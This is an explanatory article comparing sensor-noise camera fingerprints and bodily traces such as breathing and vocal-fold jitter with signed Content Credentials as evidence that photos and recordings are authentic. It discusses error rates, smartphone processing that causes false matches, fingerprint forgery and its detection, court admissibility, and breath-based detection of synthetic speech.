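# Physical and biological traces versus signed Content Credentials as proof of authentic media

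## What a trace shows and what a signature shows

Media authentication means establishing where a photograph, recording or text came from and what has happened to it since. One broad approach examines traces, the by-products that physical or bodily production leaves in a file, such as the noise of a camera's sensor, a speaker's breathing or the rhythm of someone's typing. The other attaches a signed record of origin, usually a Content Credential, which follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Microsoft co-founded this industry body in 2021, according to its report *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*. Close inspection by eye can no longer replace either approach, since people do little better than guess when they try to tell synthetic faces from real ones (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*).

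The dispute over a photograph from the war in Iran is typical. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and Iranian authorities reported 168 dead, most of them schoolchildren. Within days the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial picture of rows of fresh graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). A lawyer and political influencer in India posted that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic, and more than 600,000 people had seen that post by the time Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, checked it.

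Alt News settled the matter without any forensic test of the file. A reverse image search led back to the minister's post. Reuters had published the picture on 2 March, crediting an Iranian government media office and the West Asian News Agency. Another burial picture, posted by Iran's embassy in India, matched the Minab cemetery on Google Maps. All of this evidence came from outside the photograph. Could anything inside the file, or attached to it, have settled the matter too?

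### Four questions about one file

Whether a trace or a signature is more useful depends on what is being verified. Jia and colleagues argue that a verifier should start from one bounded claim and ask which evidence bears on it. The question "is it authentic?" combines at least four claims.

One question, that of integrity, is whether anyone has altered the file since a stated earlier time. People may alter a file for mundane reasons. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* describes a picture that John Swinney, leader of the Scottish National Party, shared from a press call in Edinburgh. Text in the picture was garbled, and agency photographs of the same scene showed a darker billboard. The party said it had edited the picture to bring out a billboard lost in the sunlight, and that the people were "100% real".

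Another question is which device or person produced the file. The answer and the list of later edits make up the file's provenance.

Whether a human was involved in making a picture rarely has a clear answer, because cameras and editing software do so much on their own. *Content Authenticities* (Moruzzi, Tallyn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with 34 people who work with or study media, and concludes that "authenticity" covers several different needs. It also notes that LinkedIn and Meta at first labelled whole images as AI-generated when someone had used an AI tool on one small region. For text, whether a human was involved is often the only question that matters, and there is no lens or sensor to help answer it.

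The last question, whether what the file shows is true, is separate from the others. A second picture from Minab showed mourners leaning over body bags, and a British MP shared it as the schoolchildren's funeral. The strike had reportedly happened, but the picture was AI-made. The earliest account that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, could find posting it said it had done so "symbolically". Real footage can also be used to deceive. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians cheering in line at an aid site in Rafah. Many viewers called it AI-generated, but Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot object to the video's use as propaganda, with a deceptive story told around real footage, and no test of a file can detect that.

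### Traces and signatures

A trace is an unintended effect of production that an examiner later interprets statistically. For instance, the pixels on a camera sensor differ slightly in how strongly they respond to light, which leaves a faint fixed pattern, called photo response non-uniformity (PRNU), in the photographs that sensor takes. An examiner who has the camera, or several pictures from it, can calculate a score for how closely the noise in a disputed photograph matches that pattern. The method requires no preparation when the picture is taken, so it also works on old pictures and on pictures by people who have never heard of it.

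A signature is a deliberate statement by the holder of a cryptographic key. The holder might be a camera, a newspaper or an AI company, and the statement might be "this camera captured this file" or "our model generated this". A signature check either passes or fails, but it works only if somebody chose to sign at the time, and it covers only what was stated.

If an examiner had the camera that took the picture of the Minab graves, traces in the picture could have tied it to that camera. This would have weakened the claim that the picture was AI-generated but left its date and place open. A signature from the Iranian media office would have shown that the office issued exactly this file, but it would not have reassured anyone who believed that the office fabricates pictures. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), states that valid provenance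 data does not prove content true, and that how far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer.

Some tools, such as watermarks, fall between traces and signatures. A watermark is a deliberate mark, usually invisible, that software hides in the pixels or the sound. A decoder has to recover it from altered and noisy copies, so reading it can go wrong in ways that checking a signature cannot. The Intercept (2026) gave Gemini, Google's chatbot, a doctored photograph from the White House's X account. Gemini can check for Google's own watermark, SynthID. It first answered that Google's AI tools had manipulated the image, but on the third try it said that Google's AI had not made it.

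### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A signature check is exact because it relies on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short code of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 always gives 64 characters. Its code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while its code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3 and is just as different in the remaining characters. Designers build these functions so that nobody can find two files with the same code, so a matching hash shows that the file is the same down to the last bit. But a hash doesn't show how much a file has changed. Saving a photograph at slightly lower quality changes the code as completely as painting out a person.

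A digital signature ties such a code to a key. The signer keeps one number private and publishes others that go with it. In a toy version of RSA, one of the standard schemes, suppose the public numbers are 33 and 3, the private number is 7, and the photograph's hash is 4 (real hashes are much longer). The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can then raise 16 to the 3rd power, divide by 33 and get back the hash, 4. If someone has changed the photograph, its hash is no longer 4 and the check fails. A forger could work out the private number in a minute with numbers this small, so real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long.

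This arithmetic shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the file. It does not show who the holder is, and anybody can make a pair of keys and call it "Reuters". To link a key to an identity, an organisation called a certificate authority confirms who the applicant is and signs a certificate, a short statement that the public key belongs to them. The checking tool keeps a trust list of authorities it accepts, so it can flag a home-made "Reuters" certificate that has no listed authority behind it.

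A signature still leaves uncertainty about who held the key, how well they guarded it, and whether what they signed was correct, though not about the mathematics.

### Thresholds and error rates

With a trace, the uncertainty is visible because the examiner gets a score and someone must choose the detection threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. Suppose a hypothetical test scores photographs from 0 to 100 on how well they match one camera's noise pattern, and an examiner runs it on 100 pictures from that camera and 100 from other cameras.

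| Threshold | Camera's own pictures accepted | Other cameras' pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| 50 | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| 70 | 80 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The middle column gives the true positive rate, the share of real matches that the test accepts. The right-hand column gives the false positive rate, the share of non-matches that it wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold lowers both. At 50 the test misses 5 per cent of the true matches and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the others, and since the two kinds of error are equally frequent there, 5 per cent is its equal error rate. Researchers like the figure because it puts a whole detector into one number. It is a poor guide to using one, though. A court that might convict on the result would want the bottom row or something far stricter, and would accept missing some matches to get it. (How many of the accepted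 items are right also depends on how common real matches are in the pile.)

The term "false positive" often causes confusion because its meaning depends on what a test is looking for. In a camera match, it means attributing a photograph to the wrong camera. In AI detection, it means flagging a real photograph as AI-made or altered. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), written for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five commercial detectors on 15 authentic news pictures connected with the Iran war and on versions heavily altered with AI tools. With a threshold of 50 per cent, ScamAI flagged 6 of the 15 real pictures and caught 12 of the 15 altered ones. Sightengine flagged no real pictures but caught only 5 altered ones. AI or Not flagged one real picture and caught all the altered ones.

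The clean scores deserve some caution because they come from only 15 real pictures. A detector that wrongly flags 18 per cent of real pictures would still get all 15 right about one time in twenty.

### Detectors that look for flaws

Those five products look for signs that a generator made or changed the image, so they belong to neither family. Human experts can look for the same signs by eye. Siwei Lyu, the forensics researcher who examined the false funeral picture for Full Fact, noticed identical portraits on several of the shrouds, smeared faces in the middle distance, and anatomically implausible limbs.

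The flaws that image generators leave are unintended by-products, as traces are, but they support a different conclusion. Sensor noise that matches a known camera is evidence for a physical origin, while a generator's flaw is evidence against one. Finding no flaw proves very little, because the image may come from a generator that is new to the detector. Jia and colleagues stress that failure to find manipulation is not evidence of authenticity. Flaws also change from one generator to the next, whereas sensor noise comes from the camera's hardware and does not change when a better image model is released.

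The benchmark results that Jia and colleagues collect support this. FatFormer, a detector from 2024, scored 98.2 per cent accuracy on one standard test set and 76.7 per cent on another. Re-digitising, which means capturing a displayed or printed image afresh, hurt performance even more, with several established methods recognising between 0.1 and 46.3 per cent of the fakes. Jia and colleagues would judge a detector by its performance in the worst relevant setting instead of its average, which seems right when the result might lead to an accusation.

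Real objects can also have flaws that look like AI errors. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online for his family when Bluesky users decided he was AI-generated because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. He spent hours defending himself as a real person. Alimardani and Rigot explain that misspelled decorative English is common on mass-produced textiles.

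### Five ways a check fails

Young and colleagues sort attacks on signed records, watermarks and fingerprints into three groups: misattribution, removal, and overloading the checking service so that nobody can use it. Their list covers only attacks on deliberate marks. Including traces, honest mistakes and audience behaviour gives five kinds of failure.

**Imitation** is producing the signal without the process it stands for. A forger might copy one camera's noise pattern into another image, or sign with a stolen key. An attacker can also add an AI company's watermark to a genuine photograph to make it look synthetic, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack.

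With **false input**, a genuine device records something staged or synthetic. A person can photograph a screen showing an AI image (recapture) or type out an essay that a chatbot composed (copy-typing). The sensor noise is then real, the keystrokes are human, and the camera's signature is valid. The checks correctly identify a real camera and a human typist, but the viewer wrongly concludes that the scene was real or that the typist composed the essay.

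A signal can be lost before a file reaches its viewer. A screenshot can remove a signed record entirely, while recompression tends to weaken a statistical signal gradually. Jia and colleagues define a signal's durability as the chance that it remains readable after the changes a file is likely to undergo on its route. A durability of 0.9 means that the signal survives nine times in ten, and the figure applies only to that route.

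A **wrongful rejection** occurs when a genuine item fails the test. In October 2026, Google updated its AI detector after Full Fact (2026) found that it had marked five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who posted the images denied that AI had been used.

**False denial** occurs when people say a real recording is fake. It can happen without a faulty test, or any test at all. In 2018 researchers coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage this gives to anyone with something to hide. A wrongful rejection by a test can encourage false denial. When the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a café video to counter rumours of his death in a missile strike, users shared a 96.9 per cent "likely AI" score from the detector Hive as proof that he had been killed. Comparison with other footage of the café showed that the video was genuine. A filter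 or light edit had apparently blurred the background and misled the detector.

People can also use an altered copy of a real photograph as evidence that authentic images are fake. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital, and the altered version was shared as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. It kept circulating after the investigator Tal Hagin found the original.

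## Sensor noise in photographs

A digital camera's sensor is a grid of millions of photodiodes, which turn light into electric current. Small manufacturing imperfections make some pixels always read slightly higher than others, even in a photo of an evenly lit white wall. These differences form the photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU) pattern, which lasts as long as the sensor and differs even between two cameras of the same model.

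The error grows with the light. A pixel that reads 1 per cent high gives 202 where it should give 200, but only 20.2 where it should give 20, so dark pictures carry the pattern weakly. The usual model is:

I = I₀ × (1 + K) + Θ

Here I is the recorded image, I₀ is the clean image that a perfect sensor would have recorded, and K is the pattern of sensitivity errors (0.01 for the pixel just described). Θ covers all other noise, such as random variation in how many photons arrive. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel. The method depends on Θ changing from one exposure to the next while K stays the same.

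### From photographs to a camera fingerprint

Nobody can measure K directly from ordinary photographs, because nobody has the clean image I₀. The standard procedure, which Martin, Maxion and Newman (2024), in *Forensic Camera Identification*, describe step by step, gets round this with a denoising filter, F. The filter smooths away fine grain, and its output stands in for the clean image. Subtracting that output from the photograph leaves the noise residual:

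W = I − F(I)

The residual contains the sensor's pattern, but also the random noise and some of the scene, since the filter mistakes certain edges and textures for grain. In a single photograph K is far too weak to pick out. The examiner therefore combines the residuals of several photographs from the camera (Martin and colleagues used 30) with this formula:

K̂ = Σ(W × I) / Σ(I²)

The hat on K marks an estimate, and Σ means adding up over all the photographs, separately for each pixel. Suppose a pixel's true K is 0.02, and three photographs record it at brightness 100, 200 and 50. Without other noise, its residuals would be 2, 4 and 1. Suppose noise changes them to 3, 3.5 and 0. Multiplying each residual by its brightness and adding gives 300 + 700 + 0 = 1,000. The squares of the brightness values add up to 52,500, so the estimate is 1,000 divided by 52,500, or about 0.019. A plain average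 of residual over brightness would have given 0.016. The formula does better here because it gives more weight to bright photographs, in which the pattern is stronger. If the remaining noise is random and follows a bell curve, the result is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of K that makes the observed residuals most probable.

Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel and leave software to fill in the other two, and JPEG compression works in blocks of eight by eight pixels. Both processes leave faint patterns that many cameras share, which forensic researchers call non-unique artefacts. To suppress them, the examiner subtracts the average of each row and column from the estimated noise pattern and filters out repeating patterns, which leaves the camera fingerprint.

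### The score and the threshold

To test a questioned photograph, the examiner extracts its residual and multiplies the camera fingerprint by the photograph, pixel by pixel. The product is a prediction of the camera's pattern in that scene. The software then calculates the correlation between the prediction and the residual, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely they rise and fall together.

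Even a true match gives a tiny correlation. What makes it detectable is the number of pixels: in a 12-megapixel photograph, pure chance produces correlations of around 0.0003, so 0.003 is already remarkable. The software finds out what chance produces by sliding the prediction across the residual and calculating the correlation again at every shift. (This also finds the right alignment if someone has cropped the picture.) The score is the peak-to-correlation energy, or PCE:

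PCE = (highest correlation)² / (average squared correlation away from the peak)

A peak of 0.003 against a background of 0.0003 gives a PCE of 100. The usual threshold is 60, so the peak must be nearly eight times as high as the background.

### The tests that made the method's name

An early attempt to identify individual cameras relied on the current that pixels produce in darkness, so it worked only on very dark pictures. In 2006, Jan Lukáš, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan published *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise*, the founding paper of the present method. They already had prosecutions in mind. Barker (2006), in *Research links digital images, cameras*, a Binghamton University news item, likened the technique to matching a bullet to a gun by its scratches. Fridrich said in the article that defendants in child abuse cases often argued that their camera had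 not taken the images, or that the children in them were not real. A match to the defendant's camera would bear on both claims.

In *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009), Goljan, Fridrich and Filler tested how reliably sensor noise links a photograph to its camera. They used 1,053,580 JPEG images from Flickr, taken with about 6,900 cameras of 150 models. At a threshold of 60, the method recognised 97.62 per cent of true matches and wrongly matched 0.0024 per cent of non-matching pairs, or about one in 42,000. They also compared single images with a whole database of camera fingerprints, as an analyst might to find out whether any known camera took a picture. The chance of a false match grows with the number of cameras searched. At one in 42,000, comparing one photograph with 100,000 unrelated cameras would produce two or three false matches on average.

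People who post on Flickr tend to choose their better pictures, and Martin and colleagues suspected that the 2009 figures might not hold for bad ones. They tested 8,400 photographs from 28 smartphones, some deliberately too dark or too bright. On normally exposed pictures, the method recognised every true match and wrongly matched one in 1,250 of the others. On dark pictures, the false positive rate rose to about one in 185. On bright pictures, the method recognised only 82.9 per cent of true matches. The study is much smaller than the 2009 one, but it is relevant because evidence photographs are often badly exposed.

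### Phones and cameras that share a pattern

Image processing in modern cameras is a bigger problem than exposure. A phone may merge several exposures into one picture, combine neighbouring pixels, reduce grain with machine learning and blur the background. If any of these steps leaves the same faint pattern in photos from every phone of a model, that pattern gets into each phone's fingerprint, and the fingerprints of different phones begin to match.

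Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, showed how common this had become. They collected more than 33,000 Flickr images from 45 smartphone models and 25 camera models, with up to about ten owners for most models. They built a camera fingerprint for each owner from 20 to 35 pictures and tested it against pictures other people had taken with the same model. This is the hardest comparison, and the one that matters when a suspect owns a popular phone. The results below are the shares of other people's pictures that scored above 60.

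| Model | Resolution | Wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone XS Max | 12 megapixels | 0% |
| iPhone 11 Pro | 12 megapixels | 8.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 | 12 megapixels | 18.1% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro | 40 megapixels | 0% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro | 20 megapixels | 27.4% |
| Leica Q2 | 47 megapixels | 38% |
| Fujifilm X-T30 | 26 megapixels | 99.2% |

Iuliani and colleagues checked whether the supposed strangers were one person with two accounts. Fujifilm writes the camera's serial number into each X-T30 file, and the numbers differed. The iPhone 11 Pro matches all came from three owners, whose location tags put them far apart. A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because the wrong matches often scored higher than the typical right one.

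Iuliani and colleagues could not find a single cause, and later work suggests that there wasn't one. The Leica's false matches, for instance, came from editing software. Butora and Bas (2024), in *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*, examined seven sets of Leica Q2 photographs. Five produced false matches, and all five carried metadata from Adobe's Lightroom or Photoshop. (Iuliani and colleagues had screened their files for more than 90 editing programs, but Adobe-processed pictures evidently got through.) Butora and Bas then ran a blank image through the Adobe software and found a faint tile, 128 pixels on each side, repeated across the result. Adobe staff told them that the tile was there for dithering, which adds fine noise to prevent visible bands in smooth areas such as skies. Adobe has used it since at least 2014.

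The tile is hard to remove because it varies with the content of the picture, with the JPEG quality setting, and by about 10 per cent with the type of computer. So Butora and Bas estimated it separately for each set of photographs and subtracted it before calculating the camera fingerprint. After that, the false matches for the Leica disappeared.

Apple's pattern comes from portrait mode, which blurs the background to imitate an expensive lens. Blurring also removes the natural grain, so the phone adds artificial noise to keep the background from looking strangely smooth beside the sharp face. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025), in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, found that this noise comes from one base pattern, fixed for a given iPhone and iOS version, which the phone scales according to the brightness and the light-sensitivity setting. One of the three iPhone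 11 Pro owners whose fingerprints collided had posted only portrait-mode pictures. Other people's portraits matched that owner's fingerprint, but their ordinary photographs did not. Leaving the blurred regions out of the comparison greatly reduced the false matches but left less of the picture to compare.

*Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025) describes a pattern of diagonal correlations shared by the international versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+. This pattern is so much stronger than the sensor's own that the standard score cannot distinguish the four models, let alone two phones of the same model. Newer S models seem to no longer have it, but Samsung's mid-range Galaxy A54, A55 and A56, the last released in 2025, share a diagonal pattern of their own.

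Raw files, which hold the sensor's data before most processing, do not contain the diagonals, so they offer a way round the problem for some phones. With a fingerprint made from raw files of one Galaxy S10, Vázquez-Padín and colleagues recognised 94 per cent of that phone's ordinary pictures and wrongly matched none from the other phones in the test. But an examiner can take raw pictures only with the phone in hand, and the mid-range models do not save them. The international phones also have different chips from the American ones that Iuliani and colleagues tested, and a pattern unrelated to theirs, so the 18.1 per cent for the Galaxy S10 in the table remains unexplained.

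### Thirty phones in 2026

Identifying each manufacturer's pattern is slow, and a software update may change it. In October 2026, Loison, Bammey and colleagues tried a way of cancelling the shared pattern without knowing what it was (*A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*).

The method assumes that a shared pattern raises a photograph's score against every phone of the model by a similar amount. It takes the score against the suspect's phone and subtracts the average score against other phones with the same model and software version. Suppose a photograph scores 900 against phone A, 800 against B, 820 against C and 780 against D. All four scores exceed the customary threshold of 60, so each phone would be identified as the source. The average for B, C and D is 800, so phone A's adjusted score is 900 − 800 = 100. The same calculation gives about −33 for phone B, about −7 for C and −60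 for D, leaving only phone A with a high score.

Loison and colleagues tested this on 30 recent phones, ten each from Apple, Google and Samsung. They used 20 photographs from each phone to build its fingerprint and another 20 for testing. All the photographs had default processing and no digital zoom, and the team compared only phones of the same model and software version. For each group, they set the threshold so that 5 per cent of mismatched pairs passed, then counted how many matching pairs passed.

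| Phone and software | Phones in group | Standard score | Score minus same-model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 4 | 9 of 80 photos | 75 of 80 |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 4 | 11 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 4 | 42 of 80 | 62 of 80 |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 6 | 61 of 120 | 72 of 120 |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, largest group | 5 | 30 of 100 | 44 of 100 |

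On iOS 26.1, Loison and colleagues had to raise the standard score's threshold from 60 to 1,527 to limit wrong matches to one in twenty, and only 9 of the 80 genuine photographs then passed. The subtraction increased that number to 75, which is good evidence that the individual sensor's pattern survives the iPhone's processing and is only masked by the shared pattern. The gains on the Google and Samsung phones were much smaller. For the Samsung group in the table, the improved score still missed more than half of the genuine photographs.

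Loison and colleagues say that none of this is ready for casework. A false positive rate of 5 per cent is about 2,000 times the rate in the 2009 test. They could not measure a much lower rate because each group had at most six phones, which gave only 240 wrong pairings in the iOS 26.1 group and just 40 in some others. They also chose the thresholds on the same photographs they used to count successes, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

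The most serious limit is that the calculation assumes the true phone is among the candidates. If police had never seized phone A in the example above, phone C would score 820 minus the average of 800 and 780, which is +30, and would look like the best match although it had nothing to do with the picture. Adding a phone to the group or removing one also changes the score. A court usually wants to know whether one particular phone took the picture, and would want an answer that doesn't depend on which other phones the laboratory had. Loison and colleagues suggest using a fixed set of phones known not to be the suspect's, but they have not yet tested this.

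### Copied fingerprints

These errors are all unintentional, but a camera fingerprint can also be forged. Estimating the fingerprint requires only photographs from the camera, and many people post theirs in public. A forger can add the estimated pattern to a different image, which then appears to come from the victim's camera. In *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, Geradts (2026) confirmed in simulations that such a forgery can clear the threshold of 60 with no visible change to the picture. Geradts works at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and police forces use the institute's software for comparing sensor noise.

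*Sensor Noise Camera Identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, 2010) introduced a defence called the triangle test. Averaging never removes random noise completely, so a pattern estimated from 20 photographs still contains a little of the random noise from each. When the forger plants the estimate in another image, that image takes on both the camera's pattern and these traces of noise. Two genuine photographs from one camera share only the camera's pattern, but the forgery also shares a little random noise with each of the 20 photographs the forger used, and the test looks for this excess.

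To determine what counts as an excess correlation, the accused makes a new fingerprint from photographs the forger cannot have had, such as newly taken ones. Suppose an old holiday picture and the disputed image each have a correlation of 0.1 with this fingerprint. If the two pictures share only the camera's pattern, the correlation between them should be about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. (The actual test also corrects for scene content and fingerprint quality.) A correlation of 0.02 would suggest that the forger used the holiday picture. The test thus indicates which photographs the forger used, which gives the accused a concrete defence in court.

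The test becomes less reliable as the forger uses more stolen photographs to copy a camera's noise pattern. Goljan and colleagues forged six test images and set the test to falsely flag one innocent photograph in 1,000. When the forger had used 20 photographs, the test identified all of them. With 50 it identified between 60 and 100 per cent, depending on the image, and with 100 only between 20 and 76 per cent. Beyond about 200 they expected it to be unreliable for single photographs. Testing photographs together improves detection. For one image forged using 100 photographs, testing them singly identified 48 per cent, but testing 40 photographs together, about half of them stolen, detected the forgery 99 per cent of the time.

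The accused also needs innocent pictures from the camera. Goljan and colleagues calibrated the test on 669 of them, though they thought far fewer might be enough. Someone who has sold the camera and deleted the photographs would struggle to provide them. If the forger has made at least two fakes with the same stolen pattern, however, the accused can compare the fakes with each other and needs none of the stolen pictures. This comparison detected between 40 and 85 per cent of fakes whose pattern came from 100 stolen photographs, at the same false alarm rate.

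Geradts's results look better than those from 2010, but they come from an easier setting. In 100 simulated trials, the triangle test detected every forgery at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and 99 of them at 1 per cent. The forger used only ten photographs and the sensors were simulated, so the thresholds do not carry over to real cameras. It is more useful for examiners to know that a textbook threshold, three standard deviations above the average, wrongly flagged 13 per cent of innocent images as forgeries. An accused person could use such an error to discredit a correct match, so Geradts wants laboratories to set the threshold from a reference group of images known to be unrelated.

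An AI-generated image can in principle be made to pass as a photograph from a particular camera, because the copied pattern does not depend on where the underlying picture came from. Geradts counts synthetic images among those a forger might start from, and cites research from 2025 that extends the transfer of fingerprints to AI-generated images, though the simulations did not include any. There are also learned methods, in which a neural network imitates a camera's traces without the explicit averaging that the triangle test relies on. These weaken the link between the forgery and the stolen photographs, and Geradts considers it an open problem to find a detector for them that an expert could explain to a court. The forger would still need the file's compression settings and the traces of its colour processing to fit the victim's camera. It is not known how often an AI image with a planted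 fingerprint would survive an examination that checks all of this.

### What a match proves

If a shared pattern and forgery have both been ruled out, a sensor noise match proves that a particular sensor captured the image. It does not show who was holding the camera or when. It also cannot show that the scene was real, because a photograph of a print or screen contains genuine sensor noise too.

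Even if a picture as a whole matches a sensor's noise pattern, part of it may have been altered. An examiner can check the picture block by block for areas where the pattern is missing, which may reveal a pasted object. But portrait mode also removes the pattern from the background, so a gap in a picture from a modern phone may be due only to background blur.

A failed match is weaker evidence than a successful one, because overexposure, compression and resizing can all prevent a genuine photograph from matching its camera. Merging several frames can do the same, since it shifts parts of the picture by a few pixels and spoils the alignment. An examiner who finds no match therefore cannot conclude that the picture is synthetic. The method also requires the camera, or pictures known to come from it, so it is much more useful to a photographer defending a picture than to a reader who finds it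 online.

### Sensor noise in court

In the United States, federal courts and most state courts use the Daubert standard, from a 1993 Supreme Court case, to decide whether to admit expert evidence. A judge may consider whether the technique can be tested, whether it has passed peer review, whether its error rate is known, whether standards govern its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. The judge need not require all of these. Some states still use the older Frye rule, under which judges consider only general acceptance.

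Sensor noise arguably does well on most of these points, and Martin and colleagues credit the 2009 test with standardising the method for court use. Iuliani and colleagues cite *United States v. Railey*, a 2011 federal case in Alabama, as an example of its use in court, and say that police forces around the world use the method, often to investigate child sexual exploitation. Marco Fontani, one of Iuliani's two co-authors, was a product manager at Amped Software, which sells a tool for the method, so the warnings about false matches came partly from within the industry.

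Guidance for expert witnesses contains little about sensor noise. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025), from a working group of American forensic practitioners, lists six cases in support of image authentication. All six depended on metadata, such as dates and software names stored in the file. In the defamation trial between Johnny Depp and Amber Heard, for example, metadata showed that someone had imported a picture into editing software. Sensor noise appears in the guide's list of scientific papers but in none of its cases, so an examiner under challenge will not find a ruling there that weighed the method and approved it. Courts have not necessarily rejected the method, because the list is a selection and a trial judge may admit expert evidence without publishing reasons.

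The error rate is now the difficult question. An expert who quotes one in 42,000 is using a 2009 figure for cameras of that time. For a dark picture from a phone, Martin and colleagues' figure of about one in 185 would be more accurate, and for some models Iuliani and colleagues' results rule out any confident answer. An honest expert would have to give a rate for the model, the software version and the kind of picture in dispute, but for most current phones nobody has measured such a rate on a large scale.

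Researchers at the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence have proposed reporting a likelihood ratio instead of a plain yes or no (CSAFE, 2022). The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect's camera took the picture than if another camera did. A crude version divides the share of true matches that pass the threshold by the share of false ones that pass. For the 2009 test, this is 97.62 per cent divided by 0.0024 per cent, or about 40,000. For the standard score on an iPhone 17 Pro Max with iOS 26.1, at the threshold that Loison and colleagues used, it is 11.25 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or a little over 2. Their improved score raises it to about 19, based on four phones.

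## Breath, voice and pulse in recordings of people

A recording of a person carries traces of that person's body as well as sensor noise from the recording device. Speakers have to breathe, their vocal folds vibrate a little unevenly, they pause to work out what to say, and their skin changes colour slightly with each heartbeat. Researchers have proposed that synthetic speech and video lack these traces or reproduce them inaccurately.

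A breath or pulse test usually checks whether a signal resembles that of living people in general, whereas an examiner uses a camera fingerprint to check whether one particular sensor took a picture. Breathing also varies enough between people to help identify a speaker. Designers have to give these tests examples of real and synthetic recordings, and the results depend heavily on which ones they pick.

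### Breath, vocal folds and planning

People speak while breathing out, so they must stop regularly for air. *Every Breath You Don't Take* (Layton, de Andrade and colleagues, 2024) gives an expected rate of 8 to 14 breaths a minute. An audible breath is louder than silence and softer than speech, and most of its energy is at low frequencies. Speakers tend to breathe where a sentence allows a break, because they plan their breaths along with their words.

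The vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx, open and close a hundred or more times a second to produce the voice's pitch, and no two cycles are exactly alike. If four successive cycles last 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0 milliseconds, neighbouring cycles differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 milliseconds. The average difference is 0.13 milliseconds, or about 1.3 per cent of a cycle. This variation is called jitter, and the equivalent variation in loudness is called shimmer. Speech also varies over longer timescales, as speakers slow down, pause or say "um" while they choose their words.

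Text-to-speech software doesn't need to breathe, and its developers optimised it for fluent words. According to *Modeling, Scaling, and Decoding* (2026), which describes a recent speech generator, they often filtered breaths, sighs and laughs out of the training recordings. Written text also doesn't usually mark where breaths belong. *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Staněk, Frič and colleagues, 2026) explains that most systems still do not model breathing explicitly, so breaths may be missing or appear in unnatural places.

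### Counting breaths

Layton and colleagues, at the University of Florida, built a detector to exploit this weakness. To build a program that finds breaths, they first marked every breath by hand in ten podcasts by four speakers, just over five hours of audio. The program slides a 20-millisecond window along a recording in steps of 2.5 milliseconds. At each step it measures the energy in 128 frequency bands, the overall loudness, and how often the sound wave crosses zero, which happens far more often in a hiss than in a vowel. A small neural network takes two seconds of these measurements at a time and classifies each twentieth of a second as breathing or not. The program then discards any detected breath shorter than 150 milliseconds, because the podcasts contained none that short.

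Suppose a one-minute reading contains nine breaths of 0.4 seconds each, the first starting at 5 seconds and the last at 55. The rate is nine breaths a minute, the average length is 0.4 seconds, and the average spacing between starts is 50 ÷ 8 = 6.25 seconds. A simple classifier learns which combinations of these three numbers are typical of human readers. The crudest version needs no training and treats a recording as synthetic if any of the three numbers is zero.

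Layton and colleagues tested the detector on audio versions of online news articles. They collected 277 synthetic and 56 human readings from four outlets, with no outlet in both the training and the test set. The test set held 33.6 hours of audio from 205 synthetic and 27 human readings. The best classifier classified all of them correctly. Even the crude rule was right about nine times in ten, so most of the synthetic voices had little or no detectable breathing.

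They compared this with a large neural detector, then the best performer on ASVspoof 2021, a standard benchmark. The detector was built on a speech model trained on 436,000 hours of audio. It recognised all the synthetic readings but also labelled 24 of the 27 human ones synthetic. After further training on the news articles in the training set, it sorted those articles perfectly but labelled every article in the test set human, apparently because it had learned to recognise the training outlets.

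The breath detector's perfect score is less impressive than 232 correct answers suggests, because the detector only had to tell one outlet's synthetic voice from another outlet's human readers. Two of the study's four outlets used synthetic voices and two used human readers, and the test set contained one of each. The same classifier made six mistakes on the 101 training articles, so the test outlets may have been easier. The study also left out recordings that mix real and synthetic speech, where some of the breaths would be genuine. Layton and colleagues expected their detector to do worse once synthetic voices included frequent breaths.

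### Thirty-six markers of a living speaker

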